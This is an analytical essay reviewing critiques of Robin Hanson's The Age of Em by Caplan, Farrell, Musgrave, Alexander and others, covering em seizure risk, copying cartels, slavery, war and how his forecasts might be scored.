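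The calculation also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that ems are hostile, with a 5 percent risk of seizure in each generation, and a 90 percent chance that they pose no such risk. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5 percent, the same as Caplan's. But after 100 generations it is about 10 percent rather than 40, because the generations share whatever makes them hostile or friendly. The number of generations matters much less if the risk depends mainly on laws and loyalties that last.

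Caplan answers this in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It. He expects the risk to rise because, within a few generations, ems would develop their own identity and social networks. They would also vastly outnumber the humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing. If the risk per generation were 0.5 percent for the first 20 generations and 2 percent for the next 20, the total would be back at about 40 percent. Hanson's own summary lends this some support, since he expects ems to feel gratitude but not respect towards humans, and to divide into those who remember the human era and those who don't.

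Hanson did not challenge the arithmetic. He replied on Overcoming Bias that Caplan had read more reassurance into his words than he could offer. He had called it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become like retirees, which is quite different from telling people not to worry. Caplan responded at Econlib that guarantees weren't the issue. He said his own argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out about a year into the era, and asked Hanson whether it was wrong and, if so, why.

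His figure of 40 percent doesn't quite make that probable, and the 0.5 percent is only an illustration. But he deserved an answer, because Hanson's hope depends on the risk per generation being very small. To keep the total risk over 40 generations below 1 percent, the risk in each must be below about one in 4,000. Hanson seems aware of the problem. In the summary of his chapter on retirement, he writes that instability in em civilisation limits how long a slow retiree can expect to live, and that the same is true of humans, who are naturally slow. He also recommends mixing human and em institutions, which would give ems more to lose from a seizure.

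Caplan himself doesn't expect a seizure, because he thinks employers would copy docile people. He meant his calculation to show what follows if Hanson is right that ems will be like ordinary humans.

Baum doubts that ems would need to seize human wealth. If they are so much smarter than humans and want profit so much, they could surely trick, threaten or entice humans into giving it up. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that some people have always been much smarter than others, yet the less smart have usually kept their wealth, often great wealth. He added that wealth and intelligence are only weakly correlated today, and that retirees control a great deal of wealth despite having less physical, mental and social power than workers. He thought humans should worry more that the em era would last only a year or two and that nobody knows what comes next.

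History supports Hanson on intelligence, but it has no example of a difference in speed like this one. If a human takes a day to consider a contract, the kilo-em who drafted it has nearly three years to prepare the next. Humans could hire ems to represent them, but would have to trust those ems.

Gradual losses of this kind would also do less damage than a seizure, at least if the economy grows as fast as Hanson expects. Suppose ems talk humans out of 5 percent of their share of total wealth in every generation, and 40 generations pass in a year. Humans would end the year with about 13 percent of their original share. If the economy doubled every month, they would still be more than 500 times as rich as when the year began. If it doubled only once that year, they would have lost about three quarters of their wealth.

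## Stable outcomes the forecast leaves out

Whether ems would seize human property depends partly on what each em expects the others to do. If nearly everyone respects property, a thief risks punishment and a bad reputation. If everyone expects the others to seize property, an em who holds back ends up with less. Economists call a situation an equilibrium when nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Both situations are equilibria, and they can arise with the same technology, wages and people.

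Traffic is a simpler example. Once everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road, no driver gains by switching to the other. Someone who knows all about cars and roads can predict that a country's drivers will keep to one side, but has to look at its history to find out which. A country can change sides only if its drivers switch together, as in 1967, when Sweden ordered everyone to switch on the same morning.

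Several of Hanson's forecasts have only one answer. For example, the time light takes to cross a city doesn't depend on what ems believe about each other. But he also forecasts how many copies clans make, who owns ems and how often they go to war, and in these cases an em's best choice depends on what others choose. Even if all his assumptions are right, several stable societies could be possible.

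### Clans that agree not to copy

Hanson expects wages to fall because any worker gains by making another copy, even though all the workers would earn more if everyone stopped. This argument holds if they choose only once, but the large clans would deal with each other repeatedly for subjective centuries.

Suppose two clans of lawyers choose in every round between restraining their copying and copying freely. The table gives one clan's payoff.

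| | The other clan restrains copying | The other clan copies freely |
|---|---|---|
| This clan restrains copying | 3 | 0 |
| This clan copies freely | 5 | 1 |

If they play once, each clan does better by copying, whatever the other does, so both copy and get 1. This is Hanson's forecast in miniature. If they play indefinitely, each can adopt the rule of restraining its copying as long as the other does, and copying freely for ever after any breach. A clan that keeps to the rule gets 3 in every round. A clan that breaks it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round. Keeping to the rule pays if

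3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

where δ is how much a clan values income in the next round compared with the same income now. This simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. So two clans that give the next round at least half the weight of the present one can keep wages up without a government.

Free copying is also an equilibrium, because a clan that expects the other to copy forever can only lose by holding back. The payoffs don't determine whether the clans copy freely or hold back. Clans that started under a licensing law might keep restraining themselves after the law ended, while clans that started by rushing to copy would find it hard to stop.

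With Hanson's doubling time, a dollar invested today might become two dollars in a month, so a clan should value a dollar next month at about fifty cents. If a round lasts a calendar month, δ is one half, which is only just enough. But a kilo-em lives about 83 years in that month, so rivals have plenty of time to notice extra copies and respond.

Restraint is harder when clans can hide their copying. If the other clan discovers a breach with probability q in each round, the condition becomes

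δ ≥ 1/(1 + q)

For restraint to hold, the discount factor δ has to be about 0.91 if a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of discovery in each round, and about 0.99 if the chance is 1 percent. Shorter rounds raise δ but also leave less time for discovery in each round, so restraint depends on how long a programme stays secret. At Hanson's growth rate, restraint holds if clans discover such programmes within about six weeks on average.

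Restraint is even harder to maintain among many clans. Hanson expects about a thousand clans to earn most wages. If each had a 99.9 percent chance of keeping to the rule in a given round, all of them would do so only 37 percent of the time, and restraint would soon collapse. A more forgiving rule would survive small breaches but would also encourage them. Punishment is also hard to target, since copying freely in response to one cheat lowers everyone's wages. Clans outside the agreement earn little, so they have nothing to lose by entering the trade.

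A thousand clans would therefore probably need inspectors, and Hanson doubts that strong enough surveillance would be manageable. But in his forecast, police spurs study private information and report only the violations they find. He also expects monitoring to get easier in the em era, as he writes in *The Future of Slavery*. Large numbers of secret ems would also give off heat. At the 60 watts per kilo-em that his 1994 design implies, a million hidden kilo-ems would need 60 megawatts of cooling.

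Restraint inside one city therefore looks feasible. Restraint between nations is harder, because a nation that copies ems freely can outgrow its neighbours and refuse to admit inspectors. If restraint did hold, Hanson's physical forecasts would still apply, and there would still be short-lived spurs and cheap training. But wages would stay well above the cost of hardware, there would be far fewer ems, and the economy would grow more slowly. The ems would not be poor, so Hanson could not infer from poverty that they would have farming-era values.

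### How quickly societies become efficient

Hanson would expect competition to break up a cartel like this, and Farrell's main objection is to that kind of reasoning. Farrell thinks the book combines an evolutionary view of society with the idea that evolution quickly reaches arrangements that are efficient for the world as a whole. He says economists with evolutionary leanings often assume this, but he finds it implausible. Real firms do grow somewhat alike, but he attributes this at least as much to politics, and to people's preference for others like themselves, as to anyone finding the best way to run a firm. He expects evolution to find new equilibria only haltingly and in unexpected ways.

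Many forecasts in the book depend on quick convergence. Hanson expects ems to adopt new institutions because they are more efficient, including markets where speculators bet on the results of decisions, random juries of voters, and the sale of votes and citizenship. In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander calls this a "dangerous assumption for futurology". The engineer John Watkins reasoned the same way in 1900 when he predicted that English would drop the letters C, X and Q. Spelling is an equilibrium, like driving on the left, because a writer who drops C while everyone else keeps it saves a little effort but annoys her readers.

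Farrell says his scepticism vaguely corresponds to Karl Popper's arguments against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let scholars predict its course. Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it and nobody can predict future discoveries. He accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. Hanson's forecast is conditional and takes the most important invention as given, so Popper's argument does not rule it out from the start. But ems would then make further discoveries over thousands of subjective years, and Popper's argument applies to those.

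Farrell relies more on Ernest Gellner, who was sometimes Popper's ally and sometimes his opponent. Farrell quotes a passage from *Plough, Sword and Book* in which Gellner wants scholars to find the principles that produce the range of alternatives open to people, "even if specific prediction continues to elude us". In the copying game, that would mean working out that both restraint and free copying are stable without predicting which will happen.

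Hanson answered with the comparison between weather and climate. On Overcoming Bias, he also asked what use it is to look at possible futures if we can't learn from them which kinds are common. He asked whether Farrell really believes that moves away from efficient practices are as likely as moves towards them, which would make much of economic history an illusion. He guessed, charitably, that Farrell overestimated Hanson's confidence, and described his scenario as a single point with his uncertainty spread widely around it.

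Hanson is right that there is some tendency towards efficiency, and Farrell can accept this while disagreeing about how fast it works. Hanson's own account of history gives Farrell some support. In the book's *Introduction*, he says people today behave in unprecedentedly maladaptive ways because the industrial world changes faster than cultural selection can adapt. He expects the em era to last about as many doublings of the economy as past eras did. If that was too few doublings for industrial societies to become well adapted, it may be too few for ems. Hanson can reply that ems are too poor to survive many mistakes, and that a successful team can spread by copying instead of waiting for others to imitate it. This makes fast convergence plausible for work practices within firms, but less so for laws and forms of government, which are harder to copy.

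The climate comparison also has a problem, because a climate can have more than one stable state. In simple models of the Earth's heat, a planet covered in ice reflects most of its sunlight and stays frozen, while the same planet with little ice stays warm. To forecast its temperature, we need to know which state it started in. Similarly, if there is an even chance that em lawyers earn $3 an hour or $20, the average is $11.50, a wage that nobody would earn. Describing the uncertainty as a spread around one point works if the possible futures are all variations on the em world, but it is misleading if they form separate groups.

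### Ems as property

In Hanson's scenario most ems are free workers. Caplan (2016) argued at Econlib that a large majority would effectively be slaves. He expects that most people won't see ems as human, and that legal systems will follow. Humans would at first control which brains they copy and the copies' conditions, so they could choose slavery. Law and morality aside, he thinks the only selfish reason to avoid slavery is not knowing how much a worker can do. An owner of ems could find out by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, then demand the same output from every other copy on pain of torture. Caplan sees little reason for human control to weaken later, since treating ems well would cost more as their numbers grew, and docile ems would be unlikely to rebel.

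On Econlib, Caplan explained that threats were often wasteful in historical slavery because owners didn't know how much each worker could produce. An owner who threatened to execute everyone who produced less than the top tenth would have to kill nine workers in ten. Identical copies of an emulation can all reach about the same level, so he thinks their owner could set a demanding quota and seldom have to punish anyone.

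Peter McCluskey, in a comment on Caplan's post, objected that this is plausible only if the work stays much the same for a long time. A human who checks on kilo-ems once a day sees them about once every three of their years. McCluskey compared this to the situation of sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, which was not a typical setting for slavery that worked well. The fastest managers might do millennia of work between checks. He expected a company under close human control to be too static to compete with one whose managers had more discretion. An owner could use ems as overseers but would then have to trust them.

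Caplan and Hanson also disagree about whether fear makes people good at difficult work. Hanson said that, according to research on motivation, threats of pain are useful only for the most routine physical labour, and that Stalin's and Hitler's slaves were not known for their productivity. Caplan again discounted research on workers who are free to quit, and added that the labour camps existed mainly to crush enemies. His counterexample was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists "worked in the shadow of death" and quickly gave Stalin the bomb. He admits that this is only one case, and it is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet scientists had a stolen American design and still tested their first bomb four years after the war. American scientists, who could resign, had taken about three years without a design to copy, though in a much richer country.

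After this exchange, Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery and distinguished four kinds of arrangement:

- Under full control, the owner directs the slave's actions and uses pain freely, as in mines and on plantations.
- Under mixed control, the slave decides many details and keeps some earnings, as domestic and skilled slaves often did.
- Under debt, the worker chooses her own job and home but owes a fixed payment or a share of her income.
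- Under ransom, the worker or her associates buy back her freedom.

He concludes that complex jobs favour mixed control or debt, because workers who must be attentive or creative are harder to force. Since most em jobs would be complex, he expects full control to be efficient only in some small parts of the em economy, and thinks debt would be good enough for the rest. He also notes that the first ems would be copies of rich volunteers in a world that forbids slavery.

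He says slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in the American South, but the true share before the Civil War was about a third. Slaves were a minority even there, so his general point still holds.

He adds that if the law allows slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill every job in which slavery is profitable. When wages are close to subsistence, small differences in output determine which jobs those are. Suppose hardware costs $3 an hour and free ems earn $3.30. If fear makes an em 10 percent less productive, her owner loses money. If it makes her 10 percent more productive, he can undercut every employer of free ems. He also has to cover the cost of supervision from the 30-cent gap between the wage and the hardware cost. Slavery could therefore take over simple trades and be absent from complex ones.

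Hanson told Farrell that much of the book doesn't depend on whether ems are slaves, but that some parts do, such as the discussion of how ems who are unknowingly slaves might find out. He is right that the wage forecasts don't depend on it, since the rent paid to an owner would take the place of the wage. Growth, cooling, spurs and cheap training would also be much the same. But slaves would not own property through their clans, vote or save for retirement, and their owners would decide whether they married. So if ems were slaves, most of Hanson's forecasts about clans and politics would fail, as would many about family life.

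### Hierarchies instead of markets

Farrell complains that Hanson is inconsistent about slavery. Sometimes Hanson suggests that ems can detect it and refuse to cooperate, which would lead to fairly free markets, and sometimes that slavery makes little difference to his argument. The second position reminds Farrell of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's model of a "jungle" economy, in which the strong take what they want from the weak. The strongest person takes the best goods she can use, the next strongest chooses from what is left, and so on.

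Suppose a strong clan takes the fast computers and leaves a weak clan the slow ones. This outcome is stable. It is also efficient in the economist's sense that nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off, since any change that helps the weak clan hurts the strong one. So even if Hanson is right that societies become efficient quickly, that doesn't show whether they will use markets or force.

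Farrell's example of a society built on force comes from Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, which describe a civilisation that spans the solar system and is full of emulated minds called gogols. The techniques that create gogols can also reshape and break them, so the civilisation has vast hierarchies of exploitation. Farrell thinks the future will be strange in ways closer to Rajaniemi's vision than to Hanson's, in which hierarchies either serve the market or give way to it. Hanson replied that he doubts his views and Rajaniemi's are such opposites, since Rajaniemi likes Hanson's book and wrote a blurb for it.

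Hanson himself expects em firms to be larger and better managed than today's, and thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, because leaders could run faster than their subjects and put their own spurs (copies made for short tasks) in positions of trust. A trillion workers need 12 layers of bosses if each boss directs ten people. If each layer loses 5 percent of the ruler's purpose, 54 percent reaches the bottom, compared with 89 percent if the bosses are copies of the ruler and each layer loses 1 percent. Rulers have always had to rely on officials with aims of their own, and copying would reduce that problem, at least until the copies diverged.

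A ruler who wanted as much output as possible would add workers until another one would produce no more than its hardware cost, as a market would. Low living standards, fast growth and dense cities could therefore survive in a command economy, especially if several rulers were competing, though Hanson's auctions, betting markets and elections might not. Rajaniemi's world also requires engineers to be able to reshape minds at will, and Hanson assumes they can't, so it is partly a different scenario and not just another equilibrium of the same one.

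### War and the state

Musgrave finds the book much too optimistic because Hanson doesn't seriously consider how failures of coordination and negotiation could lead to war and predation. Musgrave notes that the longest description of em wars takes up two and a half pages. In the summary of that chapter, Hanson says that poverty suggests more war and older minds suggest less. He expects big cities to mean fewer small wars but more big ones, and thinks ems would fear the destruction war causes even if they didn't fear death.

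Musgrave expects ems to fight because they would care about status, clan loyalty and intellectual property, which are hard to divide. Suppose two clans dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is worth 40 to each clan, so both would prefer to split the prize evenly. But if the prize is to be the highest-ranking clan, they can't split it. The clan that has to accept second place gets nothing from peace and would rather fight. It might accept money instead, or agree to toss a coin, but only if it trusts the other clan to honour the bargain.

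Fast growth adds a reason for war that Musgrave doesn't mention. If one city doubles its economy every month and a rival of equal size doubles every six weeks, the first is about three times as large after half a year. The slower city might prefer to attack while it could still win.

One way to avoid these problems would be to modify ems to be peaceful. But Musgrave thinks that even one predatory em that could copy itself might upset a peaceful society, like a lion among sheep. He expects ems might then divide into types such as doves, hawks and vultures. In the standard version of this idea in biology, hawks always fight, while doves give way to hawks and share with other doves. The stable share of hawks is

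p = V/C

where V is the value of the prize and C is the cost to a hawk of losing a fight. If the prize is worth 10 and losing costs 40, a quarter of the population are hawks. Ems might face a smaller cost, because a destroyed em could restart from an archive copy. If losing cost 12.5, four fifths would be hawks. Hardware would still be expensive to replace, so this does not mean constant war, but Hanson's point that ems need not fear death may cut both ways.

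War would also strengthen governments, so Hanson's light regulation would be unlikely to survive. Musgrave argues that the possibility of war makes room for central authorities that can organise collective violence, and that Hanson would then need a theory of the state to replace his roughly anarcho-libertarian one. A state strong enough to draft soldiers would probably be strong enough to license copies, which no authority could do in the case of the thousand clans. But a state that feared its neighbours would want as many workers and soldiers as it could get, so wages might fall anyway. The relation between speed and signal delay would be the same, but the forecast of a few giant cities would be in doubt, because an enemy could destroy a large part of a nation by hitting one of them. Governments would therefore have a reason to spread ems out.

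### An economy without people

Competition might also gradually remove what is human about the workers. Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* develops this idea from his review of the book, using the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to drive her child to soccer. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots, the executive with software and the shareholders with an automated fund, and sells its batteries to other companies for their trucks. Each replacement raises profits, but if every company did the same, the economy would keep growing without serving anyone.

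Alexander himself raises a good objection. Every company starts with human investors and human customers, so even a long chain of companies that own one another should end with people. A steel company and a maker of mining robots could sell only to each other forever, but nobody has a reason to pay for this, so he thinks it could arise only by accident. He also fears that automated companies would be nearly impossible to regulate. He doesn't expect any of this to happen, because he thinks superintelligent AI will arrive first, but he thinks something like it would follow from Hanson's assumptions if the workforce had no human-like minds.

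In his review, Alexander describes how mind tweaks could let an employer who controlled the switch to an em's reward centre make it want nothing except its current task. He considers this worse than slavery, and he sees almost no interesting difference between a world that uses such tweaks fully and one with no human workers at all.

Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that he doubts thoughtless workers would be the most productive in the early em era. He argues that human habits evolved because they were useful and often still are. Workers who take breaks produce more, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind may notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who only do the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. He concedes that he can't offer long-term assurances.

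This is a good argument about the first tweaked ems, since people who understand minds poorly shouldn't expect to improve one by removing large parts of it. But one of Hanson's readers pointed out that a company would adopt an em that did the same work with 10 percent less computing, and copies of it could take over an industry. If a trimmed kind of em began as 1 percent of the workforce and multiplied 10 percent faster than the rest every month, it would make up only about 9 percent after two years. But if employers replaced their other workers with it, it could take over within weeks. Hanson's forecast of human-like ems is therefore safer if the era is short and employers are slow to switch.

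Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* relates Alexander's economy to dystopias that Bostrom described earlier. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* considers futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. Bostrom argues that under some conditions the only remedy may be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits help future intelligent beings survive and multiply. Hanson also writes that without strong regulation by a government spanning the universe, living standards should eventually fall close to subsistence. Both attribute these outcomes to unregulated competition, but Hanson says most ems would still find it good to be an em.

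If the workers stopped being human-like, the forecasts about growth and the physical world would still hold, as would the argument that cheap copies bring wages down to the cost of hardware. Everything Hanson infers from studies of people would fail, including his forecasts about marriage, religion, swearing and clan loyalty. Human owners might still get rich at first. Fuller, whose review Hanson quotes on his blog, warns that ems who had changed enough might neglect humans as humans neglect other primates. Hanson agrees that this could eventually happen, but expects relations during the em era to be more like those between workers and retirees.

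### What the chapter on variations covers

In the summary of his chapter on variations, Hanson expects typical em speeds to rise at first and then fall during the era, while humans hardly change. Most of the 13 variations he lists there change one feature of the em world:

- The technology could differ through shallower emulation, faster progress in other AI, hardware designed for particular clans, weaker computer security, quantum computing, or the merging of minds.
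- The ems could differ through larger changes in brain size or a later age of peak productivity.
- The society could differ through many more viable clans, clans that break apart, smaller cities, laws against copying, or stronger global governance.

The last two could support restraint in copying. Faster progress in AI could lead to Alexander's economy. None of the 13 is a world in which most ems are slaves, rulers have replaced markets, or cities are at war. Hanson discusses slavery and war elsewhere in the book, but as features of his main scenario that he expects to be limited, rather than as alternative stable societies in which many of his other forecasts would fail.

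The same chapter does cover some factors that could determine which of these societies emerges. Ems require cheap computers, good scans and accurate models of brain cells, and Hanson thinks any of these could arrive last. He expects a broad transition that people see coming if computers arrive last, a narrow one that people see coming if scans do, and a narrow, unexpected one if cell models do. He also thinks the first cities to support ems and the first humans to be scanned would gain advantages.

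An unexpected transition would give lawmakers the least time to decide who may own or copy an em, and a narrow one could leave those decisions to a few people. Clans that got used to copying freely in the first weeks would be hard to restrain later, and owners who began with slaves would have a fortune to spend defending slavery. Hanson recommends speeding up work on cell models, which would make an unexpected transition less likely.

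## How the forecasts could be scored

Nobody can compare Hanson's forecasts with events until somebody builds cheap ems, and perhaps not even then. Critics have judged the book anyway, and some of their disagreements with Hanson come from using different standards. A forecast can be true, follow from accepted theory given its assumptions, or help somebody decide what to do, and it can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

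### Truth, consistency and usefulness

In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, the journalist Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' forecasts, explain why conditional forecasts are hard to test. Before a judge can score "if policy x, then outcome y", she has to decide whether anyone carried out x as the forecaster meant it. If y doesn't happen, the forecaster can say that x didn't quite happen either, as some experts in Tetlock's studies did.

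Suppose ems arrive in 2090, in an economy where other software already does most jobs, and turn out to be well paid. Hanson could correctly reply that he had assumed other software would be less than halfway to human ability, so his reasoning about wages would remain untested. Even if every assumption held, there would be only one em world to learn from. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) warns that nobody can reliably estimate accuracy from isolated predictions, especially ones selected after the event.

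On Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked critics to accept his main premises and judge how well each forecast agrees with what simple, widely accepted academic theories imply. He was less interested in their views on how likely the scenario is or whether it would be good. He added that a critic might personally disbelieve a forecast that meets this standard.

The standard's great advantage is that experts can apply it today. But it can't detect mistakes that a whole field shares, and it gives no clear score where accepted theories conflict. For example, standard arguments imply both that cities will grow when congestion falls and that people will spread out when communication gets cheaper. Hanson's forecast of giant em cities follows from the first argument and conflicts with the second.

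Readers have also praised the book for uses that do not require its forecasts to be right. Baum recommends it as a baseline for later studies of emulation. Alexander says on Slate Star Codex that it is a good way to learn about the present, because Hanson draws on almost every science. For example, a reader can learn how fast mental fatigue builds up at work, even if nobody ever emulates a brain.

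### A rank among professors

Hanson's book contains hundreds of forecasts, so almost anyone can find some that look mistaken, and readers can't judge the rest from a few objections. He therefore asked Caplan to imagine giving the same task to a large random sample of tenured social scientists. Each would apply standard theory from many fields to the em scenario and make as many forecasts as possible where theory seemed likely to do substantially better than chance. Hanson wanted to know where he would rank among them for accuracy and number of forecasts.

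Caplan answered at Econlib (2016) that Hanson would rank at about the 20th percentile of the professors for accuracy, but at the 99th or even the 99.9th for number of forecasts. He gave the low mark for accuracy because no standard theory predicts whom employers would copy. He thought that if they copied robot-like people and kept the copies as slaves, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong.

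This reason doesn't support the ranking. If the professors have no theory of whom employers would copy, they would have to guess, and it's hard to see why most would guess robot-like slaves. Those who guessed as Hanson did would make the same mistake, if it is one, so it wouldn't lower his rank relative to theirs. For Hanson to do better than only a fifth of the professors, the other four fifths would have to share more of Caplan's view than Hanson does, or forecast better on other topics. Caplan gave no evidence for either.

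Hanson's proposal has a flaw too, because a professor could earn a high mark for accuracy by making five very safe forecasts. One way to combine accuracy with ambition is to give each forecast

points = 0.25 − (f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster states, and x is 1 if the forecast proves correct and 0 if it doesn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything gets zero. A professor who makes five forecasts at 95 percent, and is as reliable as she says, can expect about one point in total. A professor who makes a hundred at 70 percent can expect about four, but if only half of them prove correct, he loses four. Hanson couldn't enter this contest with the book as it stands, because he expresses most of his confidence in words.

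### Five pages chosen at random

When Caplan took up Hanson's challenge to check five random pages, he limited himself to the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, which make up three of the book's six parts. He used a random number generator to pick pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. He then reprinted passages from each page on his blog, Bet On It, and commented on them one by one.

On growth and innovation (page 189), Caplan agrees that copying whole teams would help productive firms displace weaker ones. He also agrees that a more competitive economy would grow much faster, though he means by a few percentage points a year. Hanson expects less product variety, but Caplan expects more because the humans will be extremely rich. Hanson thinks dense cities would help innovation, but Caplan isn't sure what density would mean among ems. Hanson also expects most innovation to consist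 of small improvements, as it does now. Caplan asks why this pattern wouldn't reverse if the innovators were copies of a few people.

On page 216, which is about cities, Caplan accepted only the remark that larger cities could make society more complex, calling it "very vague, but ok". He doubted that ems would be safe from theft and disease, because computer viruses could plague them as germs plague us. He also rejected the forecasts of huge cities and merging nations.

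On page 241, which is about copied teams, Hanson writes that ems could take comfort in knowing that most upsetting events were part of the clan's plan. Caplan thinks ems would be upset only by doing a bad job for their owners, and he doubts they would form clans. He says he would need a lot of background to understand a passage about whether copied teams would share their old parks or move to duplicates. He doesn't dispute a general statement that em lives would differ from ours, but again considers it vague.

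On page 304, which covers identity and habits, Caplan accepted only the passage on brand loyalty, and he found that vague. He rejected Hanson's forecasts that ems would feel secure in belonging to a large clan, that clans would discourage open disagreement among copies, and that each clan would keep a recognisable look. He was puzzled by the idea that ems might plead mental illness to escape obligations.

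Page 336 is about biological humans. Caplan agreed that people without property are likely to starve. He thought the rest could live like retirees, but only if ems are robot-like. He denied that the human share of wealth would shrink, because he expects humans to own the ems and therefore everything. Hanson wrote that redistribution among retired humans wouldn't discourage work, and Caplan replied that humans would tax the ems instead. Caplan also disputed Hanson's claim that humans are too slow to participate in em events, arguing that chief executives participate in firms whose details they have no time to follow.

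| Page | Caplan agrees | Caplan disagrees | Too vague or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 216 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 241 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 304 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 336 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 15 | 4 |

Caplan said he didn't know how to score this and asked readers for suggestions. He judged Hanson "only 80% wrong", down from his earlier estimate of 90 percent. He disagreed with 15 of the 23 passages, or 65 percent. If the four vague or unclear ones also count as failures, the figure is 83 percent, close to his verdict.

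Hanson reached his lower figure of 63 percent on Overcoming Bias by setting aside four passages and counting "very vague, but ok" as agreement, which left 12 disagreements in 19. Excusing the six that come from Caplan's belief in robot-like ems lowers the figure to 31 percent. The same comments can yield figures from 31 to 83 percent, depending on who counts them and how.

The scoring should include one of the passages that Hanson set aside, the forecast about nations. He said Caplan had misread it and that it meant only that if most ems live in a few cities, they must also live in a few nations. But Hanson had written that nations and cities "would merge", and Caplan was responding to that wording.

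Hanson also complained that Caplan had cited no sources, although Hanson had asked for a comparison with academic consensus. The complaint is fair, because Caplan mostly compared each passage with the em world he himself expects, so his marks depend partly on his assumption about who is copied. For example, he called the passage about retirees basically right if ems are docile, but wrong if they are as human as Hanson thinks, because he expects ems that human to turn on their owners within a year or two. Hanson counted this as agreement, but his own standard holds his premises fixed, and on those premises Caplan had marked the passage wrong.

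The pages were chosen at random, but only from half of the book. That half left out the part on physics, whose forecasts about signal delays and heat are the most secure in the book. Hanson also counted about 35 claims on the five pages and didn't know how Caplan had chosen his 23 passages. A sample of this size could easily be off by 20 percentage points by chance. Using more pages would reduce that error, but 32 points would still depend on whether the judge believes in robot-like ems.

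### Would other analysts reach the same forecasts?

If Hanson's method applies accepted results, other competent people who use it should get similar answers. Baum doubts they would, writing that "different authors would often reach different conclusions about the same topic". His example is Hanson's five pages on combinatorial auctions, where people bid on packages of goods, and prediction markets, where they bet on future events. Hanson has long promoted prediction markets, and Baum thinks these pages tell readers little about ems and mainly promote the two schemes for society today.

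Another economist could use social science to argue that ems would not adopt prediction markets. Hanson has wondered why so few organisations use them now, when they are cheap and improve forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock suggest on Cato Unbound that such markets threaten high-status people, because they could show that famous pundits forecast little better than their readers, and that lesser-known experts inside companies struggle to outperform their assistants. Hanson expects ems to care about status too, so em managers would have the same reason to resist. He can answer that harsher competition among ems will force firms to use whatever works. Accepted theory supports both arguments and doesn't settle which effect is stronger.

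Caplan and Hanson are colleagues in economics, and Caplan granted the technological premise before he began. Yet he agreed outright with only four of the 23 passages. This probably understates how much two analysts would agree, because Caplan was looking for mistakes and Hanson had already made his choices. A better measure would come from analysts who answer the same questions without seeing each other's work. The usual statistic is

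κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the share of questions on which two analysts agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and each analyst says yes half the time, c is 0.5. Two analysts who agree on 70 percent of them get a κ of 0.4, which is much less impressive than 70 percent sounds. Nobody has done this for the em scenario.

Analysts could all reach the same forecasts and still be wrong. But where their forecasts conflicted, at most one could be right, and readers would learn how much of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* comes from social science and how much from his own judgment.

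### Forecasts of the distant future

Hanson argues in the book that people can forecast the future, and cites several past successes. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted population accurately. Richard Albright later judged their forecasts 80 percent right about computers and communication and 50 percent right about other technology. A separate team scored about a thousand published technology forecasts and found them more accurate than chance, even 10 to 25 years ahead. Hanson's longest-range example is John Watkins's 1900 article on life a century later.

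In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander judged only eight of the 28 predictions in Watkins's article even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that send pictures across the world, but he also expected strawberries as large as apples, the extinction of all insects, and a two-day crossing to England on a vessel that was part submarine. Alexander added that Hanson's other examples looked only 10 to 30 years ahead, and that most were simple numerical estimates, not pictures of a whole society.

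This evidence is also limited because technology forecasts are about whether or when something will arrive, while most of Hanson's book is about what would follow from the arrival of ems. If technology forecasters do better than chance, that gives some support to his guess that ems will come within about a century, but almost none to his account of wages or marriage. Of his main examples, only Watkins's article contains many social predictions looking a comparable distance ahead, and most of those failed.

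The scores themselves are also questionable. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought Albright's method reasonable enough that repeating his work would add little. But Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the same organisation, concluded that such studies teach us little of value. Many old forecasts are too vague to mark. A 1980 prediction that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 prediction of "reliable weather forecasts" by 1988 is not, because it didn't define "reliable". Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and researchers usually had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so easy predictions could look impressive. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by how a 2013 study by the team that Hanson cites defined chance.

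Hanson's forecasts also vary in whether they can be checked. Observers could check whether the em economy doubles every month, or whether most wages stay within four times the cost of hardware, but not whether larger cities "allow great increases in social complexity". None of the 23 passages Caplan reprinted includes a probability.

The choice of grader matters as much here as it did for the five pages. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis reported that 86 percent of 147 predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil were right. The programmer Dan Luu checked the same list and found that 7 percent were. He also graded other well-known futurists, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and Patrick Dixon 10 percent. He thinks poor forecasters apply a few big ideas to everything and don't examine their past mistakes, while better ones know a particular field deeply.

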